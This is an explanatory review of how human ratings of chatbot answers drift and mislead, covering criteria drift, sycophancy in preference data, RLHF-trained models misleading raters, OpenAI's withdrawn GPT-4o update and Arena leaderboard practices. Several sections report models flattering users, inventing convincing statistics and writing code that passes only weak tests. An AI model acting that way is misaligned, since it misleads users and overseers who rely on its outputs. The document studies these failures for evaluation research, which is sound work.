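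Keswani and colleagues looked for longer-lasting changes by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checking how often the models for different sessions made the same predictions. The models agreed less often when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Two weeks may be too short for many people to change their moral views.

The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

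| Repeated answers | Model of the person's choices | People | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the features they cared about most |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | They started with more features and used fewer over time |
| Changing | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many features, which left some choices close |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | They changed which features mattered or answered somewhat randomly |

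Because the researchers split people at the median, the group sizes don't show how common instability is. An AI model trained on one person's choices made prediction errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

It can be hard to decide which answers to keep, for example when people used fewer features over time. Their early answers are better if they later got tired and took a shortcut, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

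A steady change in raters' standards isn't necessarily an improvement. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a test in which radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning but only 72% later that morning. Being more recent is no reason to adopt the late-morning standard. On Arena, the gradual rise in voters' standards over many months makes tiredness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the newer standard is better. The newer verdicts are better evidence of accuracy if voters have learned to spot factual errors, but if voters have simply become harder to impress, they are only better evidence of what people want now.

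### Criteria that change during grading

Standards can also change within an hour. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade. The researchers watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and then chooses automatic checks that match those marks. In the main task, GPT-3.5 had to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

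Some developers wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two developers first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another developer had a rule against hashtags and then found outputs that turned "#Nike" into "Nike". It was unclear whether the rule allowed this.

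One developer twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, even though it now seemed acceptable. This makes the grades look more reliable but makes them less valid, since they no longer reflect what the grader thinks. It would have been better to change the criterion and regrade the earlier outputs.

The study was small, with one main task and at most 40 minutes of grading, so it can't show how often criteria drift occurs. In the later study by Szymanski and colleagues, people's criteria also changed after they had seen some answers. Criteria might settle with more practice, but Shankar and colleagues doubt they ever settle completely, because a new model can make mistakes nobody has seen before.

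Criteria drift can create a false difference between systems. If a grader marks all of system A's outputs, relaxes a rule about proper nouns, and then marks system B's, B will get a better score for the same mistakes. Grading the outputs of both systems in random order spreads the change across both. The grader can also record the version of the criteria with each grade to show which grades came before the change.

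Regrading is necessary when a new or changed criterion could reverse an earlier verdict, as when "all" becomes "most", but not when the only change is a corrected typo. For a large job, the grader can start by regrading a random sample. If none of 50 grades changes, probably fewer than 6% of all the old grades would. If several change, it is safer to regrade everything the new wording could affect. Switching to a new model is also a reason to review a sample of outputs, even if the criteria are unchanged.

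### Are people tiring of AI style?

Raters might also turn against particular habits of AI writing, such as bold text, long lists or stock phrases. This change would be harder to correct for than a general rise in standards. If raters start to dislike bold text, they will penalise the systems that use it most, so pairwise choices will change along with absolute ratings. Frozen references would correct the scores only if they used as much bold text as the system under evaluation.

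Some expert readers show signs of irritation with AI style. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in language technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses without knowing where each came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses.

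The same two researchers judged both sets of papers in 2026, so this shows that the writing changed, but not that readers' standards did. Readers in 2019 might have disliked the same sentences. The two researchers also had low agreement on which uses were annoying (Cohen's kappa = 0.18), and both had expected to dislike the newer uses more.

Zamaraeva and colleagues considered whether reading so many examples had made the annotators more sensitive, which was one annotator's impression. In a later set of papers from 2026, that annotator's rate rose to 17.9%, but the other's fell to 5.0%, and the uses were different, so it is unclear whether exposure had any effect.

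Preference data suggest the opposite. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where people compared chatbot answers, the odds that raters chose an answer were 37% and 24% higher, respectively, if it contained "rather than", after adjusting for length. Other differences between the answers could explain this, or the phrase may seem careful in one answer and become tiresome only when it keeps appearing. Preference data would not show the effect of repetition across answers because raters usually judge one exchange at a time.

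Recent votes also show no general rejection of AI formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena the French government has run since October 2024. After adjusting for the models, other formatting, length and language, they found that answers with more bold text still won more often. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 53%. Headings and emoji had smaller positive associations with winning, and lists had no clear association. But the estimates combine all the votes, so they can't show whether bold text was losing its appeal.

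Two other studies suggest that preferences between AI and human writing depend on the reader and the text, though neither followed its readers over time. In Miletić and Falk (2026), *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, 20 experts found scientific passages more understandable and exciting after an LLM had revised them, yet many of their comments about LLMs were negative. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay readers preferred AI writing to human writing. Expert readers preferred human writing when the AI had received only instructions and examples, but preferred AI writing when the AI had been fine-tuned on an author's books.

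The closest evidence of a trend over time concerns writers rather than raters. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) found that texts became more like LLM writing in early 2023 and less like it from late 2023, and interprets the later decline as people avoiding a style that had acquired a bad reputation. But people may avoid a style in their own work and still prefer it in a chatbot's answers.

None of this shows that raters have come to dislike AI style. Testing that directly would require saving pairs of answers with the same content but different styles, then asking similar raters to choose between them every year. If the share choosing the version with bold text fell from 55% to 45%, a change in taste would explain this much better than a general rise in standards.

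### Pooling labels from different years

Absolute labels from different years can hide progress. Suppose raters accepted 80% of an old model's answers in 2023 and 80% of a new model's answers in 2024. In the pooled data, the models look equally good. But if raters had become stricter in between, lowering the acceptance rate for the same answers by 10 points, they would have accepted about 90% of the new model's answers under the 2023 standard. A reward model trained on the pooled labels could also undervalue features of the newer answers.

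Pairwise choices are safer to pool across periods because the rater applies the same standard to both answers. Arena's votes support this for the first eight months of 2024, but the stronger model's share fell early on, which is a reason for caution with the 2023 votes. Pooling is also riskier if people's tastes or requests have changed.

The best way to check is to have people relabel some of the old items. They should see them mixed with new ones and without dates, and some of the original raters should take part, so that a new pool of raters doesn't look like a new standard. In this invented example, people relabel 200 answers that they first labelled two years earlier:

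| | Noise only | Drift and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both times | 140 | 130 |
| Accepted, then rejected | 20 | 30 |
| Rejected, then accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Rejected both times | 20 | 30 |
| Accepted the first time | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted the second time | 80% | 70% |

In both columns, people gave the same verdict on 80% of the answers, so test-retest agreement doesn't distinguish noise from drift. Noise changes verdicts in both directions about equally, while drift changes more of them in one direction. With 200 answers, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 6 points.

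The sample has to include answers that people originally rejected. If the evaluator relabelled only the 160 accepted answers in the noise-only column, people would reject 20 of them and the acceptance rate would seem to fall from 100% to 87.5%, although their standards had not changed.

How to use old labels depends on their purpose. To measure how much a model has improved, the evaluator can adjust them with frozen references or have people relabel the old and new models' answers together. To predict what users will accept today, the evaluator should give recent labels more weight. Labels based on a mistake, such as health advice that doctors have since withdrawn, need correcting whatever their age.

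An LLM judge whose instructions contain examples that people labelled acceptable in 2023 may continue to accept answers that users now reject. Its verdicts may also change if a company hosts the model, as *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found when chatbots scored the same items over 25 days. Both people and the judge therefore need to re-score saved answers that have dated human labels.

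## Checking human preferences against independent evidence of quality

Raters can apply the same standards from year to year and still favour wrong answers. Checking whether they do requires an independent criterion, which is evidence of quality that does not come from the ratings being checked. This evidence can still come from people, as when the answer key to a reading test records the answers of several careful readers who had no time limit.

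| Criterion | Where it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Maths, factual and reading questions | The key may be wrong, or a right answer may come with false reasoning |
| Running the code | Programs with a defined behaviour | Tests can miss bugs or reject valid solutions |
| Expert error-marking | Translations, summaries, medical advice | Experts are slow and can share blind spots |
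| Later outcomes | Forecasts, advice, code for real projects | Outcomes arrive late and have other causes |

### How to run the check

The evaluator draws a random sample of items that people have already rated, then applies the criterion to each one. Whoever applies it shouldn't see the ratings, because an expert who knows which answer people preferred may check that answer less carefully for mistakes.

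Suppose the sample contains 300 pairs of answers to factual questions. In 180 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the key can't show which is better. In the other 120, raters preferred the right answer 84 times, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. To explain the 36 misses, the evaluator records features that might have swayed raters, such as confidence, length, formatting and agreement with the user. Here are the same 120 pairs, divided by which answer sounded more confident:

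| | Raters chose the right answer | Raters chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer sounded more confident | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong answer sounded more confident | 30 | 30 |

Raters were right 90% of the time when the right answer sounded more confident, and no better than a coin toss when the wrong one did. Logistic regression can separate several features at once:

log(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = b₁ × correctness + b₂ × confidence + …

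Each feature is 1 if A has the advantage, −1 if B has it and 0 if they are equal. In this example, b₁ + b₂ = log(54/6) = 2.2 and b₁ − b₂ = log(30/30) = 0, so both coefficients are 1.1. Confidence swayed these raters as much as correctness did. Confident answers may also differ in other ways, so deliberately varying the tone is a stronger test.

When people rate single answers, the equivalent measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept as correct.

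### Confidence hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what overall scores reflect. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, from 1 to 5. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

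That comparison relied on crowdworkers to find the errors. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously, and checked a sample of about 300 texts themselves. The table shows how many texts each group marked as containing a factual error. The last column is a rough minimum that assumes every error the crowdworkers reported was real.

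| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Share the crowdworkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | At least 43% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | At least 79% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | At least 91% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most, even though they had been told to look facts up. The researchers' error rates are less certain because they checked only about 60 texts in each style and knew what they were testing. But chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap for confident texts.

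### Do people reward agreement?

Raters may also reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowdworker preferences, for 23 features. With the other features held constant, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also increased that chance.

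Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each. One corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user, and was the reply that a preference model (also called a reward model) rated most persuasive out of 4,096 drafts. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They were judging replies to someone else, so their mistakes show difficulty in recognising a falsehood more than pleasure at being agreed with.

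Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an LLM first judge whether the user's claim was valid, then score how far each answer agreed with it. This grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 answers. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

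| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | "More" as a share of unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. The HH-RLHF results fit this conclusion. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points for valid factual claims and by 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. The Chatbot Arena results fit it poorly, with a preference of 14.2 points for the valid factual claims and 23.4 points for the invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer for the latter kind of claim.

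The study doesn't adjust these gaps for other differences between the answers. The two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also be better written. The study is therefore better evidence of where preferred answers agree with users than of why people chose them. But it makes a general taste for flattery less plausible, because the result changes so much with the raters and their task.

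### When a model trains on approval

If raters overlook confident errors, a model trained on their approval might learn to make its errors more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by having people judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. Ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked the readers' verdicts against an answer key and the students' against a full set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its output.

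| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so approval rose mostly because people failed to catch errors. After training, the reading model invented statistics that raters found convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests raters had time to write but failed the full set.

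Later work casts doubt on whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage, so training could make answers more convincing but not more accurate. Their ICLR blog post reports that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when they reran the Arena-vote version with full passages and a newer model. With the passages cut again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

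The rerun covered one of the three cases and did not include human raters. It undermines the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but whatever made the wrong answers persuasive, the original raters accepted up to 70% of them, and an evaluator relying only on their approval would have reported progress.

### How OpenAI missed a flattering model

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is an example from a real product. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

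The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was one of several changes, along with better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI writes that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of user feedback.

OpenAI's user trial was favourable, and the results from its standard test sets were generally good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers did not identify it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their vague unease was weak evidence by the usual standards, but it was the only sign of the fault.

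OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply hasn't yet acted on it. If the reply encouraged a rash decision, the rating won't reflect the consequences, which come later.

Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. Volunteer feedback is still user opinion, so it could miss flattery for the same reason as before. The sycophancy tests address the problem more directly because they can count flattering replies even if users enjoyed them.

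### Ratings that follow the description

People's ratings may also depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 participants one of six GPT or Claude models and a web page that introduced it. The page described the real model for a third of participants, a stronger one for another third (GPT-5 for someone using GPT-3.5, for example), and a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

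People who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before starting the tasks, compared with 4.79 among people who had read about a weaker one. The gap was smaller after three tasks but remained, even though the people who had read about a stronger model had used worse models on average. The description had no clear effect on the quality of people's work, which improved with the capability of the model they actually used.

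The researchers also looked at what made people revise their opinions. A one-standard-deviation increase in how well the model met expectations was associated with an increase of 0.47 standard deviations in its rated usefulness and ease of use, and 0.50 in its rated intelligence. The same increase in the quality of the finished work was associated with changes of −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

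The second comparison is less reliable because it depends on grades from GPT-5, which had a correlation of only about 0.30 with human grades, the same as between two humans. That much noise makes weak relationships hard to detect. But the grades did distinguish strong models from weak ones, so a large effect of quality on opinion would probably have shown up.

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, but their experiment doesn't test this. Their participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, whereas Chatbot Arena hides the names until after the vote. The results apply more directly to customer surveys and ratings collected inside a branded product. Evaluators can hide the model's name or, if they can't, ask people what they expect before they begin.

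### Explanations that don't expose errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help raters catch mistakes. Nineteen undergraduates each judged 16 answers to competition maths problems, eight with the model's working and eight without. Half the answers were wrong. The students judged correctly 80.9% of the time with the working and 83.6% without it. With 152 judgments of each kind, the difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the working may have helped or hurt slightly, but it clearly did not make errors easy to find.

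For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used LLMs as raters and a score that blind acceptance can't inflate. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a rater who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. The score instead divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation, and averages accuracy over the groups:

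v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, so v is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Training made models much more accurate without raising this score. Raters given the explanation caught 72% of the hardest errors that Tulu 3.1, a small open model, made on school maths problems before it was trained on preferences, and 60% afterwards. The most accurate models also tended to have the lowest scores. This may be partly because strong models get only the hard questions wrong, and errors on those are harder to see. Sorting answers by whether a rater could judge them unaided removes only part of this difference.

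Simplifying or tidying the wording of explanations did not help consistently and lowered scores on the school maths problems. Adding information worked better. For maths, another model compared the explanation with alternative solutions and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Human raters would probably also gain more from a source or a worked check than from simpler or tidier wording, though the students did not test these versions.

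### When the preference is the right measure

Independent evidence of quality matters less if the aim is to find out what people like. When a publisher wants to know which of two poems its readers enjoy more, their preference is exactly what it needs to measure. An expert who dislikes the winning poem has different taste, which doesn't make the data wrong. The same holds for tone, humour and the look of a page, as long as the raters belong to the intended audience and have read what they are rating.

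The evaluator still has to specify what people are supposed to be satisfied with. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the description of the model changed people's behaviour most on the acronym task, which had no correct answers. That task also came last, so the effect may have built up over the session. A company that sells a chatbot under a famous name may want to include the effect of the name, because its customers will experience it too, but a researcher who wants to know which model writes funnier acronyms has to hide the name.

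A thumbs-up records the user's satisfaction at that moment, which is enough to judge a joke. For advice about a job or a relationship, the user's opinion a month later is better evidence of its quality, and it may differ from the first reaction.

### Tests can be wrong too

Code seems to offer the most objective criterion, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to score AI-written fixes for 500 real problems from open-source software projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the scores with the judgment of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

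The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68%. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used that rate as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 34/68 = 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

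Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a fault. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections show that working code can still be unacceptable, not that the tests were wrong about whether it worked. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

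Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a problem whose hidden tests import a function by a particular name. The task never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed them separately. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and the agents' review found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely.

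Some tests required details that the task had not specified, while others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, but if 30% are broken, only 70% are sound. Each of these models must then have passed broken tasks equal to at least 10% of the total, perhaps because the tests were lax or because the model guessed the missing details.

An imperfect answer key or test can make raters look less accurate than they are. If raters and an answer key are each right about 90% of yes-or-no items and make independent mistakes, they will disagree on 18% of items, and the key will be wrong in half of those disagreements. Before concluding that the raters are wrong, an evaluator can give a sample of the disagreements to an expert who doesn't know which verdict came from the raters and which from the key. The sample should include some items where the two agree,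 because a lax test and a hurried rater can accept the same wrong answer.

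## Reading leaderboards built on public votes

A model's rank on a public leaderboard depends on who votes, what they ask and which models they see. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known one. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520.

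### Voters, prompts and opponents

In its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), LMArena says it believes an open site will attract people who reflect LLM users in general, but it offers no evidence. This matters because people of different ages can rank the same models differently.

By Arena's count, about a third of the text votes (3.1 million) concern software and IT. The mix of prompts also changes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into contests between two random models since March 2026, and it began counting those votes in May. These contests involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry regression to adjust for both biases.

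Before calculating ratings, Arena discards about 10% of votes to stop very common prompts from dominating. It also drops conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity, and votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

Every contest includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% include only public models. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, although Arena makes some adjustments. Votes on frequent pairings count for less in the regression, which makes the models' influence more equal but widens the intervals around their ratings.

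### Intervals and rank spreads

Arena publishes each model's rating with a margin of error and a rank spread, the range of ranks consistent with all the models' margins. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. The table shows four models from Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

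| Rank | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 (Meta's Muse Wonder) | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 24 (a Moonshot model) | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

Carbon's interval starts at 1,516. Only Argon's and Muse Wonder's intervals extend above 1,516, so Carbon's worst possible rank is third. The Moonshot model has a similar margin of error but a much wider range of possible ranks, because dozens of models have ratings close to its.

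### How testing several versions raises a score

Companies that test unreleased models on Arena see the results privately. By May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 such tests. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating. Random errors no longer average out, because the company has picked the version with the luckiest votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average inflation is:

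inflation = c × standard error

Here c is the average of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On Arena, models with about 1,000 votes have a margin of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. With 4,000 votes, the margin is about 10 and the standard error about 5.

| Versions tested | c | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 4,000 votes each |
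|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 10 points |

In mid-November 2026, 16 points of inflation would have lifted the tenth-placed model to third. The inflation shrinks to about 4 points if 1,000 votes from the private test count alongside 3,000 new ones, and it disappears if only new votes count.

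In practice, versions usually differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score also tends to find one that voters actually prefer. That part of the gain is real, provided the company releases the version it tested.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on two million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten, but they found none from academic labs. They concluded that only some developers knew they could test several versions. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that large companies submit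 more because they develop more.

The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a rating. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, though they report about 50 points for 20 versions elsewhere in the paper. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula for equally good versions gives about 13 points in that case, so Arena's estimate is plausible if noise is the only source of inflation. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require voters to like some versions much more than others.

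Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. As Arena pointed out, the intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. But a company that published only the higher rating would still have passed four competitors by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

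Contests also give companies prompts they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena objected that the paper put open models at only 8.8%, and said the true share was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

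The researchers tested whether the data helps by training a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts similar to Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%. An LLM judge scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's rating from human votes would have risen.

Finally, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models made up 64% of those that Arena had retired without notice. A retired model keeps a rating from older prompts and opponents, so it is harder to compare with newer models.

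### The Llama 4 that people voted for

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the model the public could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta had openly labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public version. They then noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena.

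Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to update its rules. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes may have measured that version accurately, but they were not evidence about the public one. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 95th and the public Maverick 260th. Newer models have pushed both down and Arena has changed its methods, but the gap between them suggests that the public version did not belong in second place.

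### The current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a listed model to be available worldwide as open weights, through an API or in a public service such as an app. The model also needs at least 1,000 votes, and its API must stay accessible for 30 days after launch. A company can get a rating up to two weeks before the full public release if it offers the model on Arena and confirms in writing that the public will get the same one. If the public version differs from the rated one, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

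Arena has also changed how it reports models tested privately. In May 2025, it began labelling a model's rating provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Since September 2025, every model that Arena tests anonymously before release gets a "preliminary" label until it has enough fresh votes, though Arena doesn't specify the number in its rules. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

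Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit each company to a small number of versions, such as three at a time. The current rules do neither, and a company can withdraw an unreleased model before its rating stabilises. The April rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let companies choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that can change a model's style. The October rules no longer mention this.

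Outsiders may now have less data to check the ratings. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard, but in the current one it promises only "a fraction" of the platform's data. Independent checks are especially useful because LMArena has begun selling evaluation services to AI developers.

### Removing the effect of style

Voters often prefer long, well-formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry regression. With length as the only feature, it is:

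log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = β_A − β_B + γd

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The β terms are the models' strengths after adjusting for style, and γ measures how much voters reward length. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. A difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) gives a d of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS rescaled these differences and added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

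Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. Adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Style control can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of 70 points, and its answers are usually longer. If the regression attributes 0.30 of A's 0.41 advantage in log odds to length, the lead falls to 18 points. But A's answers may be longer because they include the working that makes them correct. If half of the apparent length effect comes from that working, A's lead should be about 44 points. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Showing voters the same content at different lengths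 would help separate the effect of length from that of content.

Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, which can also be part of a good answer, such as when a user is grieving. Arena found that style affected votes differently in its search contests and stopped adjusting for it there while it investigated. The main text leaderboard uses style control, and Arena offers another without it. If a model does much worse under style control, voters may have been rewarding padding or thoroughness, and the only way to tell is to read some of its answers.

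### A few votes can change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In an older Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough. In those two votes, the second-ranked model, GPT-4-1106-preview, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook the leader, GPT-4-0125-preview.

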